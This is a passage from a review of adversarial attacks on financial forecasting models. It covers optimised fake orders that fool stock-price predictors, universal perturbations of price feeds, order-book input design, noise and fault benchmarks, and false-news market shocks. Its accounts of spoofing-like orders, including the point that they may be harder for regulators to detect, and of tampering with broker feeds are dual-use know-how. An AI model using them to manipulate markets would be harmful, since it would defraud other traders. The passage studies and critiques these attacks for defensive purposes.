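An order stays in the book after it is placed, so the simulation adds its shares to every later snapshot that includes its price, until a trade takes place at that price. The simulation then treats the order as filled and removes it. An order placed ten seconds into the minute can therefore alter up to 5,000 of the model's 6,000 inputs. The attacker could add only whole shares, and only at prices already among the ten best on either side.

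Each attack with random orders had a budget of more than $2 million. For the chosen orders, the attack followed the gradient of the model's loss, computed through the simulation, for up to 200 steps. It stopped when the prediction became wrong or the orders were worth more than $100,000.

The MLP's accuracy on Ford started at 36.56%. Random orders cut it by 3.44 points, and chosen orders worth about $24,000 on average cut it by 29.34 points. The table gives accuracy in per cent for all nine models, with the average value of the successful chosen orders and their share of the order book.

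| Stock | Model | No added orders | Random orders | Chosen orders | Value of chosen orders | Share of book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.66 | 34.39 | 16.66 | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford | MLP | 36.56 | 33.12 | 7.22 | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.40 | 35.54 | 21.76 | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.41 | 35.03 | 19.53 | $34,513 | 0.6% |
| General Electric | MLP | 36.87 | 33.65 | 9.87 | $23,853 | 0.4% |
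| General Electric | LSTM | 35.65 | 33.01 | 20.59 | $12,580 | under 0.1% |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.15 | 37.47 | 28.98 | $53,805 | 2.5% |
| Nvidia | MLP | 35.69 | 34.39 | 27.60 | $49,556 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.11 | 35.88 | 35.56 | $5,327 | under 0.1% |

The random orders for Ford stock were worth more than 70 times as much as the chosen ones but reduced accuracy far less. This is partly because, as with image classifiers, the effects of random changes largely cancel out across thousands of inputs.

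### What accuracy near chance can show

Guessing among three equal classes gives an accuracy of 33.3%, and the best of these models reached 37.11%. That gap is normal for the field, where profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few points. With 10,000 test samples, the standard error was at most half a point, so most of the margins are probably not due to chance.

Accuracy this close to chance is a poor measure of the harm random noise does, though. Even noise that destroyed all the information in the input would leave a model with about 33.3% accuracy from guessing. The MLP on Ford fell to 33.12%, so the random orders removed its whole advantage over guessing. They did the same to the LSTM on General Electric and removed about nine-tenths of the MLP's advantage there. Goldblum and colleagues' conclusion that the models are robust to noise is fair for the LSTM on Ford,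 which kept about 70% of its advantage, but not for the MLP on either stock.

Chosen orders pushed accuracy far below chance, which a loss of information alone can't do. The attacker knew the right answer for every minute and only had to move the prediction away from it. On Ford, this made four in five of the MLP's correct predictions wrong. Most of those predictions had been right by luck, since guessing would have been right almost as often, so the experiment mainly shows how easily small orders change the model's output. Models trained on nearly unpredictable data may be especially vulnerable because they tend to give all three classes similar scores, so a slight change is enough to give a different class the highest score.

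### Why Nvidia was hard to affect

At the time, Nvidia cost about $180 a share and Ford about $9, and Nvidia had roughly a fifth of Ford's trading volume. The attack worked with fractions of a share, then rounded any fraction of 0.05 or more up to a full share. A $100,000 limit allowed about 11,000 shares of Ford but only about 550 of Nvidia, spread over 6,000 snapshots and 20 prices. Nvidia's order book was also thinner, so each share moved the average further and the attacker couldn't make fine adjustments.

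Goldblum and colleagues suspect that predictors for such stocks are more robust in general, at least when they use the size-weighted average. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, repeats the rounding explanation. But some of the difficulty may come from the attack itself, which optimized fractional orders and then rounded them. A search limited to whole shares from the start might find better orders.

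### The LSTM that only looked robust

The direct attack cut the LSTM's accuracy on Ford stock by 14.64 points, half as much as it cut the MLP's. A developer who looked only at this result would have picked the LSTM as the safer of the two.

Goldblum and colleagues then tried a weaker but more realistic attack. The direct attack requires knowing how the price will move, seeing the whole minute before placing the first order, and having the victim's parameters, a combination they call entirely unrealistic. For the new attack, they computed one fixed sequence of orders on the training data and added it to every test minute. Such a sequence, called a universal perturbation, is designed to produce a particular wrong prediction, such as "fall". For Ford, the table gives the share of correct predictions in other classes that each sequence changed to the target class. The orders made up between 0.8%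 and 1.1% of the book.

| Model under attack | Sequence computed on the linear model | Sequence computed on the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.50% | 11.90% |
| MLP | 23.75% | 36.10% |
| LSTM | 31.21% | 40.46% |

The LSTM was the most easily fooled of the three, by sequences computed without any access to it.

The direct attack ought to do much better than the universal sequence, because it computes a separate perturbation for each minute and accepts any wrong answer. It overturned 80% of correct predictions on the MLP, against 36% for the universal sequence, but on the LSTM both attacks overturned about 40%. The universal sequence used more shares than the successful direct attacks on the LSTM, but it probably stayed within the $100,000 limit, since 0.4% of Ford's book corresponded to about $24,000. The direct attack therefore almost certainly missed perturbations that would have worked.

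The likely cause is gradient masking. A network's gradient can be so small or erratic that it gives an attacker little guidance, even though harmful inputs are close to the original. In an LSTM, the gradient for an early input has to pass back through thousands of steps and may shrink to almost nothing. An attack that relies on this gradient then fails because it has no useful direction in which to change the input, but an attack that uses directions computed on another model succeeds.

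Testing a model with perturbations computed on other models takes little effort and would have caught this. If those perturbations work as well as ones computed on the model itself, the direct attack's failure is not evidence of robustness. The random noise test that exposed weak defences for image classifiers would not have helped here, because random orders lowered the LSTM's score on Ford by less than one point.

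### The resemblance to spoofing

The computed orders had recognisable patterns. Attacks on single minutes were too small to notice in a picture of the book, and they concentrated at its edges, on the prices furthest from the current one. The formula for the average explains much of this. Adding *s* shares at price *p* to a book of *S* shares changes the average by

*s*(*p* − SWA)/(*S* + *s*).

In a book of 200,000 shares with an average price of $9.00, adding 1,000 shares at $9.10 moves the average ten times as far as adding 1,000 at $9.01. Trades also reach distant prices less often, so orders there stay in the book longer in the simulation.

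The universal sequences were easier to interpret. One that made the model predict a fall added sell orders, then buy orders, then sell orders again. Goldblum and colleagues describe this as feigning downward momentum, but also say that such dips and peaks make the model predict a return to the average. The second explanation seems better, because sell orders usually raise the size-weighted average. The sequence therefore ends by pushing the average up, and a fall would bring it back. Without a limit on size, one sequence fooled the model on 157 of 341 correctly classified inputs and made up 3.8% of the book. A penalty on size reduced its share of the book to 0.9%, and it still fooled the model on 123 inputs.

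Human manipulators have long done something similar by spoofing, which is placing orders to feign supply or demand and cancelling them before they trade. The appeal court's opinion in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) states that Congress made spoofing a crime in 2010 and that high-frequency trading created opportunities for it. The federal ban applies to trading on futures exchanges, as *The Evolution of Spoofing Enforcement and Avoidance* explains, though individual exchanges have their own rules against spoofing. Prosecutors still bring cases, including the one Appel (2026) reported in *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing*.

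Spoofers also avoid the best prices, but for a different reason. A large fake order there is likely to trade, which the spoofer doesn't want, as Fabre and Challet (2025) explain in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They trained a network to predict price movements on a cryptocurrency exchange from the size, timing and distance of new orders, and found that distance matters a great deal. Using the network, they estimated that 31% of large orders placed over four days in December 2024 could have spoofed the market, meaning that the orders could have moved the price profitably, whatever the traders intended.

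The law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel orders, and the attacker in the simulation never cancels any. The simulated orders therefore resemble spoofing in their pattern and effect but don't meet its usual definition. Goldblum and colleagues worry that optimised orders could be harder for regulators to detect than handmade ones.

### Traders who do not react

In a replay of historical data, nobody responds to the added orders. Real traders might follow them, which would strengthen the attack, or trade against them, which would leave the attacker with unwanted shares. The replay also takes the correct answer for each prediction from the original record, even though some of the added orders might still have been in the book ten seconds later and changed the average that the model was trying to predict.

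Models that generate artificial order flow might eventually make a better test, but current ones don't accurately reproduce how prices react to orders. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li et al., 2026) inserted a series of 100 small buy or sell orders into five neural generators for each of five Nasdaq stocks and measured how far the price moved. A plain replay, used as a control, produced no measurable response. The generators responded in all 25 cases, but too strongly. For the chip maker AMD, a given amount of trading moved the price about four to seventeen times as far as researchers have measured in real markets. In real markets, the price displacement also shrinks to about two-thirds of its peak soon after such a series ends, and none of the generators convincingly reproduced this.

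Nigmatulin and colleagues used orders that trade at once, whereas the attack on the predictors relies mostly on orders that wait, so their results can't settle how traders would respond to the attack. The results suggest, however, that running the attack in one of today's generators would give a misleading answer, probably an exaggerated one.

### Altering the price feed

An attacker can change the data on its way to the victim without changing the market itself. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, considered a hacker who intercepts the feed between a broker and a trading program, a dishonest broker, and a hacked broker. All three attacks require much more access than placing orders does. Intercepting the feed deceives a single program, while false prices from a broker reach every customer who uses its data. The attack does not affect the exchange's order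 book until a victim trades on the false prices, so the reactions of traders with accurate data matter only from then on.

The models predicted whether a stock would rise or fall over the next five minutes, from 25 one-minute records of prices and volume. A preprocessing step turned the records into 17 numbers, mostly recent returns, trends and measures of volatility. On unaltered data, a plain deep network, a convolutional network and an LSTM-based network were right 65.6% to 68.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise could therefore lower accuracy much further here than in the experiments on order books.

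Nehemya and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for each stock and model from 120 samples from three days in January 2018, aiming to make every prediction "rise". They tested the perturbations on data from the following six weeks, with equal numbers of rises and falls. The perturbations averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or 27 cents on a $1,100 stock.

With the perturbation, the models predicted a rise for more than 92% of samples on average. Only half the samples were rises, so their accuracy could not exceed 58%. The attack was weakest in the week of 2 to 8 February, when the market fell sharply and the inputs least resembled the data the attack was trained on. For IBM and Apple, perturbations computed on one model worked on the other two between 93% and 95% of the time. This is probably due in large part to the preprocessing code that all three models shared. Independently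 built systems may have less in common.

A change of 0.02% is not negligible for these models because they work with returns, not price levels. Suppose a stock typically moves 1.3% in a trading day of 390 minutes, and successive moves are independent. Its typical five-minute move is then 1.3%/√78, or about 0.15%. The perturbation is about a seventh of that.

### A random control that changed one prediction in six

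Nehemya and colleagues also tested random perturbations of the same size, which is a closer comparison than the random orders with a $2 million budget. The same-size perturbations changed the share of "rise" predictions by no more than about two percentage points on average, and the paper concludes that random noise doesn't affect the models' predictions.

Another measure in the same paper gives a different picture. It is the "untargeted fooling rate", which the paper defines as the share of samples the model gets wrong. That can't be what the numbers show. Under random noise the rate was 16% to 18%, well below the error rate of about 33% on clean data. The figures make sense if they count predictions that changed, and then they look like this:

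| Average share price | Predictions changed by random noise | Predictions changed by the universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 15.64% | 41.41% |
| $545 | 15.96% | 39.58% |
| $141 | 18.08% | 43.93% |

On this reading, random noise changed about one prediction in six. Roughly as many went from "rise" to "fall" as the other way, so the total number of "rise" predictions barely changed. The chosen perturbation changed about two and a half times as many predictions, nearly all in one direction. A changed prediction in either direction can alter a trading program's order. Random changes would tend to average out over many trades, apart from fees and lost accuracy, whereas an attacker can plan trades around a victim that keeps buying.

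The test also differed from a live attack in that its samples were separate 25-minute windows. A program that makes a new prediction every minute reuses 24 of its 25 records each time, so a pattern that lines up with one window is a minute out of place in the next. How well the attack would control an unbroken run of predictions remains untested. Neither this study nor the one by Goldblum and colleagues measured how much money a victim would lose.

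### Detection, retraining and a second broker

Nehemya and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack. They made the defender's job easier by assuming that the defender knew the exact perturbation and what share of the data contained it.

Two detectors trained to recognise altered samples, which made up 10% of the data, did badly. One compared each sample with its nearest neighbours in the training set and failed to find the altered ones. The other, a neural network, found more but raised too many false alarms to be reliable. Both got worse as the weeks passed, so a trader would have to keep retraining them. A more complex detector could be too slow for high-frequency trading.

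Retraining on correctly labelled altered samples worked better, but it also made the model less accurate on clean data. When these samples made up 40% of the retraining data, the share of "rise" predictions under attack fell from over 90% to around 70%, while accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to a little under 60%. Retraining therefore roughly halved both the effect of the attack and the model's advantage, relative to the 50% expected from guessing. Nehemya and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is unsuitable for trading. That conclusion is broader than their evidence supports, because they only retrained a finished model on one fixed perturbation. Full adversarial training might strike a better balance between robustness and accuracy.

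Their last suggestion is to buy the same data from several brokers and discard prices that don't match. This needs no model of normal market behaviour and would catch tampering with a single feed. It costs more, and feeds from different places also differ for harmless reasons such as delays and technical errors. It would do nothing against false orders placed on the exchange itself, since every broker would report the same orders.

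### Inputs that jump when a small order arrives

Some of the fragility comes from how developers arrange the data for the model. Most deep learning models of order books receive a list of prices and their sizes, ranked from the best price down. *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021) points out that a tiny order can shift the whole list.

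Suppose sellers offer 200 shares at $10.02, 300 at $10.04 and 150 at $10.05, and the model's inputs are the three lowest prices and the number of shares at each. A new order to sell one share at $10.03 becomes the second-lowest price and pushes the 150 shares at $10.05 out of the inputs. The second size falls from 300 to 1 and the third rises from 150 to 300, so the one-share order changes the size inputs by a total of 449.

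Wu and colleagues propose two alternatives. The moving window gives every price near the middle of the market its own fixed position, including prices with no orders. In the example, the entry for $10.03 goes from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes. The market-depth version records running totals outward from the middle, so the same change turns 200, 200, 500 and 650 into 200, 201, 501 and 651.

To test these, they used ten days of data on five stocks from the Helsinki exchange. They placed minimum-size orders at the empty prices and left the best buy and sell prices unchanged. The models had trained on unaltered data and had to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same. The table shows accuracy in per cent. DeepLOB is a network that other researchers designed for the ranked list, and the temporal convolutional network is a general design for time series.

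| Model | Input | No added orders | Orders added on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Ranked list | 60.14 | 50.26 |
| MLP | Moving window | 69.52 | 69.53 |
| MLP | Market depth | 71.27 | 71.28 |
| LSTM | Ranked list | 70.74 | 57.79 |
| LSTM | Moving window | 75.15 | 75.15 |
| LSTM | Market depth | 77.46 | 77.47 |
| DeepLOB | Ranked list | 77.30 | 51.35 |
| Temporal convolutional network | Market depth | 78.81 | 78.80 |

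DeepLOB was the most accurate model on the ranked list and lost the most accuracy after the change. It applies the same weights to neighbouring levels throughout the list, which makes sense only if the spacing between levels means the same thing everywhere. An earlier paper by the same group, *How Robust are Limit Order Book Representations under Data Perturbation?* (2021), reported that DeepLOB's accuracy fell to 47.5% and that it labelled almost every case "stationary". This made it about as accurate as a program that always answers "stationary", since 47% of the test cases were.

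The new inputs also made the models more accurate on clean data. But the ranked list handles this perturbation particularly badly, while the alternatives are designed to handle it well. The perturbation followed a fixed rule and used neither gradients nor a search for the worst case. Wu and colleagues also did not test random perturbations. A useful control would add the same number of shares at prices that already have orders, which would leave every level in its place. The moving window still passes changes in size on to the model, and the attack on the Ford and General Electric models used such changes.

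The size-weighted average has a milder form of the ranked list's problem, because it covers only the ten best prices on each side. A one-share order at an empty price can push the tenth price, and all the shares waiting there, out of the calculation. Goldblum and colleagues didn't let their attacker use empty prices. Empty prices are more common when the minimum price step is small relative to the share price, as one cent was for Nvidia at $180, so Nvidia, the stock that best resisted their attack, may have had a weakness they didn't test.

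## Forecasting models under random noise and structured faults

The price predictors in the order-book experiments were barely better than guessing, so noise could not lower their accuracy much. Electricity demand and temperature follow daily and yearly cycles, so they are easier to predict and the harm from noise is easier to measure. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 corrupt the history that a forecasting model receives, and most score the forecast by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual values.

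### Random noise and the scale of the error

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SynTSBench*, built artificial series from trends and sine waves, added Gaussian noise, and had 15 models predict the next 96 values from the previous 96. Because they knew the clean signal, they could compare each forecast with it as well as with the noisy future values. At high noise levels, only the comparison with the clean signal is informative, because the noise is unpredictable and most models have nearly the same error when measured against the noisy values.

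More noise did not always increase error against the clean signal. Autoformer, a transformer that separates a series into trend and seasonal parts, had an error of 0.2595 when the noise variance equaled the signal variance, but 0.0648 when the noise variance was ten times as large.

This is probably an effect of scale. The lowest possible error against noisy future values is the noise variance, which rose only from 0.59 to 1.00 when the noise became ten times as strong relative to the signal. The benchmark therefore seems to rescale each noisy series to a similar overall size, which shrinks the clean signal inside it. Dividing each error by the variance of the clean signal removes this effect. TimesNet in the table is a convolutional network, and N-HiTS combines forecasts made at several time scales.

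| Noise variance relative to signal | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet, reported error | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0035 | 0.0159 | 0.0254 |
| TimesNet, share of signal variance | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 25% |
| Autoformer, reported error | 0.1315 | 0.1121 | 0.2149 | 0.2595 | 0.0648 |
| Autoformer, share of signal variance | 10% | 8% | 17% | 44% | 65% |
| N-HiTS, reported error | 0.0010 | 0.0140 | 0.1970 | 0.8817 | 1.2221 |
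| N-HiTS, share of signal variance | 0.1% | 1% | 16% | 150% | 1,217% |

A flat line at the signal's average would have an error of about 100% of the signal variance. TimesNet still did far better than that when the noise had ten times the variance of the signal, while N-HiTS, which fitted the noise, did worse than the flat line at the two highest noise levels. Even after rescaling, Autoformer's error fell from about 14% of the signal variance with no noise to 8% with a little noise. The noise may have helped it, as noise augmentation helps image classifiers, but the results have no error bars, so the drop could also be chance.

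Zhong, Wang and colleagues found similar curves in *Towards Robust Time Series Learning via Capacity-Centric Modulation* (2026). They combined Gaussian noise, heavy-tailed noise (in which extreme values are much more common) and missing readings at five strengths, and scored forecasts against future values without noise. The error of Informer, an early forecasting transformer, rose from 0.966 to 0.978 and then fell to 0.828 at the highest strength. The error of Crossformer, a later transformer, fell each time the noise strengthened, from 0.450 to 0.409.

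Informer's error fell by 14% between the lowest and highest corruption strengths, and Crossformer's by 9%. Rescaling could account for this too. At the highest strength, the corruption had 18% of the clean signal's variance, so standardising the corrupted series would shrink the variance of the clean future values by about 15%.

The shape of the noise mattered less than one might expect. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the error of PaiFilter, a model that filters frequencies, stayed between 0.018 and 0.020 under uniform, Laplace and Student-t noise, although the last two produce more extreme values than a bell curve. Most models had even lower errors under Lévy noise, which has the heaviest tails. But Lévy noise has infinite variance, so its size can't be matched to that of the others, and the lower errors don't show that it is harmless.

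The models differed more clearly under isolated outliers. When outliers affected 10% of the readings, N-HiTS's error rose from 0.041 to 0.416, while the TimeKAN model's error did not rise. N-HiTS did worse under bursts lasting several readings, a simple kind of structured fault. Its error reached 42.4 with three bursts but was 3.9 with five.

### Random noise in pretrained forecasters

A pretrained forecasting model, or time series foundation model, is trained once on a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further training. *EIDOS* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models with noisy inputs on a benchmark of 23 datasets, scoring how well their predicted probabilities matched what happened. At the highest level of Gaussian noise, 0.8 standard deviations of the series, the errors of Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 rose by more than 50%. Under the strongest impulse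 noise (sudden spikes), their errors more than doubled.

The errors of EIDOS, Zhou and colleagues' own model, rose by about 31% and 70%. EIDOS learns to predict both the future values of the series and its own future internal representation of it, which they argue filters out unpredictable noise. But the models they compared also differ in design and training data, so the test can't isolate the effect of the training method. Chronos-2 was also more accurate than EIDOS on clean data, so EIDOS's smaller percentage rise does not by itself make it the better forecaster under noise.

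### How TS-Fault builds a fault

Random noise leaves the general shape of a series intact, so a model can often average the noise out. TS-Fault, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues released in June 2026, tests faults that averaging doesn't remove. Each model receives 336 readings and predicts the next 96. Four of the six datasets come from electricity transformers, one covers electricity use in 321 series, and one covers weather in 21 series. The benchmark tests 21 models, ranging from simple statistical rules to three pretrained models. It applies four faults at five difficulty levels to each dataset, for a total of 120 test conditions, each with 20 pairs of clean and faulty histories.

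TS-Fault first chooses where in the history to put the fault. It gives a candidate stretch a high score for any of four reasons:

- The behaviour of the series changes there, so a simple predictor fitted to one half of the stretch fails on the other half.
- The stretch is close to a peak or trough of the main cycle.
- The series is unusually volatile there.
- Hiding the stretch from a reference model moves that model's forecast a long way.

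The benchmark weights the four scores differently for each fault, adds them up, and picks at random from the highest-scoring stretches. This makes the faults more harmful than faults placed at random times. They are still milder than a worst-case attack, because the benchmark does not search for the values that would most mislead the model under test.

The simplest fault is a shock shifted in time, such as when a sensor briefly saturates while a buffer delays its reading. TS-Fault adds a spike, a decaying burst or a short plateau, then shifts, stretches or warps that part of the series.

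Another fault breaks the relation between a series and those that normally follow it after a delay. TS-Fault estimates each follower's usual delay and strength of response, then adds a shared event to which the followers respond at the wrong time, with the wrong strength or in the wrong direction. Each series still looks plausible by itself. Zhao and colleagues compare this fault to a market shock after which assets stop responding to one another in the usual way.

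The regime change with missing data simulates a grid entering emergency operation. From some point in the history, TS-Fault gradually gives the series a new trend, a new cycle and larger irregular movements. It also deletes runs of readings, most often around the change, where they would make it visible.

The last fault starts in one sensor and spreads. For instance, a drifting temperature sensor might cause a controller to disturb the machines it controls. TS-Fault picks series that help predict others and makes their readings drift, saturate, stick or become too coarsely rounded. It then passes the error on to the dependent series with a delay and a gradual decay, and deletes more of their readings where that error is large.

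### Small effects from two faults and enormous ones from the others

The table shows selected results. The percentages are the median rise in error under each fault, and the average error covers all four faults.

| Model | Clean error | Average error under faults | Shifted shock | Broken relations | Regime change | Spreading fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 8% |
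| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 6% | 0% | 15,300% | 465% |
| FEDformer | 1.072 | 24.29 | 3% | 0% | 5,100% | 270% |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.16 | 11% | 2% | 38,000% | 3,400% |
| Repeat the last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 0% | 0% | 27,400% | 2,100% |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.516 | 162.7 | 8% | 1% | 87,200% | 10,200% |

Across all 21 models, the shifted shock and the broken relations never raised the median error by more than 18%. Zhao and colleagues call an error catastrophic if it is at least ten times the clean error. They counted 884 catastrophic cases, all under the other two faults. These cases occurred in 86% of the regime-change tests and 56% of the tests with a spreading fault.

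They attribute the split to what each fault changes. The shock and the broken relations corrupt only the observations, whereas the regime change and the spreading fault alter the process that generates them.

A less reassuring explanation for the low damage from broken relations is that some models don't use relations between series. PatchTST, for example, forecasts each series separately, so a false relation can't mislead it. Tan and colleagues showed this with two series of pure noise, one a delayed copy of the other. PatchTST did about equally badly on both, while TimesNet roughly halved its error on the copy. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because iTransformer combines series and its error still rose by only 2%.

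### Does accuracy make a model fragile?

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of −0.544 between models' ranks for clean accuracy and robustness, and they warn that choosing a model by clean accuracy can be worse than choosing at random. However, they rank robustness by the percentage rise in error, which makes the same absolute rise look larger for a model with a smaller clean error. For example, faults added more error to FEDformer (23.2) than to N-BEATS (21.1), but the average ratio of faulty to clean error was 23 for FEDformer and 55 for N-BEATS.

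If we rank the models by their average error under faults instead, the correlation with clean accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about +0.05. Clean accuracy was therefore almost no help in predicting which model would forecast best under these faults, but models with better clean accuracy did not tend to do worse either. N-BEATS had the lowest clean error of all 21 models and the fourth-lowest error under faults.

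The pretrained models TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai also had the three largest increases in absolute error, between 152 and 165, so their failure is not an artefact of measuring error as a ratio.

### A new regime with the old future

The larger problem with interpreting TS-Fault is that it always scores forecasts against the original future, however much it alters the history. This makes sense when a sensor is wrong and the world has not changed. But when the grid itself enters a new regime, its future changes too.

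Suppose demand has always been near 10, but the last part of the history shows it at 20. A model that follows its input forecasts 20, while one that largely ignores its input forecasts 10. TS-Fault scores both forecasts against 10, so the first model has a squared error of 100 and the second has an error of 0. If demand had actually doubled, these errors would be reversed. A model that always predicted the long-run average would have a perfect robustness ratio of 1.

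The LSTM did use its input, though less well than the best models. Its clean error was 0.733, while a forecast of the average alone would have an error of roughly 1 on this scale. An LSTM squashes its internal values into a fixed range, so a reading far outside the normal range has little more effect than one moderately outside it. This would explain why its average error rose only from 0.77 under the mildest faults to 0.79 under the most severe.

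Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models fail because they rely on learned expectations, such as regular cycles, that the faults violate. Yet the rule that repeats the last value has no learned expectations, and its error under faults was 129.5, higher than that of every model trained on the datasets. It seems at least as likely that the pretrained models failed because they followed the faulty history too closely.

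The same rule also helps estimate how large the faults were. Its forecast is the final reading in the history, so its extra error shows how far a fault moved that reading. In typical cases, the shifted shock and the broken relations didn't move it. The published averages imply that the other two faults moved it by about 16 units, ranging from about 5 at the lowest difficulty to 24 at the highest. Researchers usually scale these datasets so that each series has a standard deviation of 1. If Zhao and colleagues did so, these two faults typically moved the final reading by about 16 standard deviations, and a simple range check would catch many such readings.

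The split between the faults therefore mixes three differences: whether the process changes, how large the change is, and whether it lasts until the forecast begins. A shock of 16 standard deviations that continued to the final reading might do as much damage as a regime change. TS-Fault also lacks a control with random noise of equal size, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from the faults' structure.

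### Sensor faults with the process left alone

Windmann and colleagues exclude process changes and spreading faults, so the physical process stays the same and the original future values remain the right target. They test eight faults one at a time: Gaussian noise, stuck sensors, slow drift, weakened signals, single spikes, missing data and two distortions of time. The four datasets cover air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer, and 862 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area.

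These faults were much smaller than those in TS-Fault. On the wind turbine data, the most harmful fault raised the error of a forecast that just repeats the last value by 32%. In TS-Fault, the same method's error rose about a hundredfold. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast shows that sensor faults don't typically raise error by thousands of percent.

The most harmful fault depended on the task. Random Gaussian noise harmed forecasts most for air quality and wind power, where models had to predict one quantity. For the electrical transformer and the roads, where models had to predict every series, stuck or missing readings were generally the most harmful. When Windmann and colleagues had the models predict only the transformer's oil temperature over the same 96 hours, faults that altered values, such as noise, drift or spikes, became the most harmful for all seven models. A likely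 reason is that losing a series matters more when the model has to forecast it. Faults at the same severity level can differ in size, so these rankings don't show whether random or structured noise is worse at a given size.

Recurrent networks again did well, and on the transformer data a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, was the most robust model, with the smallest percentage rise in error. But DLinear, a simple linear model, gave the best forecasts when sensors failed. Its error on clean data was 0.438, against 0.664 for the GRU, and it had the lowest error when each model was compared under its own worst fault.

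Chronos-2 had the largest percentage rise in error on the transformer and road data. It had the second-smallest rise on the air quality and wind power data, but its forecasts from clean inputs on those datasets were no more accurate than repeating the last value. These results partly support the finding that pretrained models are fragile, using faults for which the correct forecast is still the clean future.

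### Remedies tested on the same corruptions

Windmann and colleagues compared each remedy with an untreated model of the same design under the same faults. Adversarial training and training with random noise reduced the percentage rise in error most on air quality and wind power, where noise was the main problem. On the road data, adversarial training lowered the error but increased the percentage rise. Training on seven related faults that were not in the test consistently helped on the road data, but on air quality and wind power it helped in some training runs and hurt in others. Averaging the forecasts of several models lowered the error most consistently.

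Reversible instance normalization, a popular technique, made the models more vulnerable to faults. It subtracts the average of each input window, divides by the window's spread, and restores both in the forecast. This helps when a series drifts naturally, but a fault that distorts the average also distorts the forecast when the average is added back. On the road data, the technique lowered the average error on clean inputs by 0.063 but raised the error under the worst fault by 0.071. On every dataset and in every training run, faults increased the error by a larger percentage with the technique than without it.

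Zhong and colleagues tested a different remedy on their mixture of noise and missing readings. Dropout is a standard technique that switches off a random share of a network's internal values during training, so that the network can't memorise details. Their method sets this share separately for each training example:

1. Remove the straight-line trend from the example.
2. Split the rest into frequencies and keep the dominant ones.
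3. Measure what is left over, which should mostly be noise.
4. Use a higher dropout rate when more is left over, between 5% and 50%.

The method is switched off during prediction, so it adds no delay. At matched levels of corruption, it lowered Informer's average error by 46.0%, Crossformer's by 11.9%, and that of seven other models by 0.8% to 3.6%. Informer's error fell by 44% to 48% at every level, including the lowest, and by 35% on real data without added corruption, so most of the improvement probably came from a general reduction in overfitting. Informer also had much room for improvement. In one test on 96-day exchange rate forecasts, its error was 4.41 without the method and 2.08 with it, compared with 0.107 for PatchTST without the method.

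Filtering the input was less successful. On flu data, a filter that removed high frequencies raised PatchTST's average absolute error from 1.110 to 1.162, presumably because it also removed useful information. The dropout method has a milder version of this weakness. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it can treat informative sudden movements as corruption, and in a market such a movement might be a reaction to real news. They did not test the dropout method on faults like those in TS-Fault.

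### What carries over to markets

Zhao and colleagues did not test financial data, and their ranking of models probably does not apply to it. Electricity demand and temperature tend to return to familiar levels, so a model that reacts weakly to recent readings loses little accuracy. Share prices behave more like a random walk, in which each change is independent of the past and the best forecast is the last value. On an artificial random walk, Tan and colleagues measured an error of 5.38 for this last-value forecast, 5.51 for the best of 15 deep learning models, and 84.5 for TSMixer. A model that ignored the latest price would withstand errors in the price feed, but it would be of little use for predicting price levels when the feed was accurate.

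Many trading models use returns rather than prices, so a fault in the price feed reaches them in a different form. Suppose a feed sticks at $50 while the true price rises steadily to $51. The model receives a series of zero returns, then a return of 2% when the feed recovers. The fault barely affects the average price, but it makes a steady rise look like a flat period followed by a sudden jump.

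The testing method carries over to markets better than the results do. Developers can insert stuck prices, delays and gaps into recorded market data, then compare forecasts made from the original and altered versions. The recorded future is the right target when the feed is broken. A real change in the market needs a different target, and perhaps a model trained on simulated market changes. A market version of TS-Fault could score each regime change twice, once against the recorded future, as if the feed were wrong, and once against a future in which the new regime continues. A model that did well on only one score would be either ignoring its input or relying on it too heavily.

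## Trading agents that read false news and posts

A trading system that reads the news can make bad trades even when every price it receives is correct. One false report can reach thousands of traders and programs at once.

### Two reports that moved the market

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a US news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. According to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 1% in two minutes, from 14,697 to 14,554. It had recovered the full loss ten minutes after the post.

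Nobody has established whether computers started the fall. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, reports that the market analyst Eric Hunsader found no reaction from high-frequency trading firms until 15 seconds after the post. Most trading programs respond within milliseconds, so Hunsader concluded that people sold first and programs followed the falling price. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, instead blames a program that searched trusted news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". The two accounts are partly compatible, because a delay of 15 seconds makes a fast program unlikely but not a slow one, and Rogow's sources suspected a fairly small firm. Regulators had not identified the firm when he wrote.

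*First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2018) provides firmer evidence that some programs trade on machine-read news. It studies errors made by a service that classifies news articles for trading programs. The errors moved share prices even though the articles gave no reason for it, but the effects were small and the market corrected them quickly.

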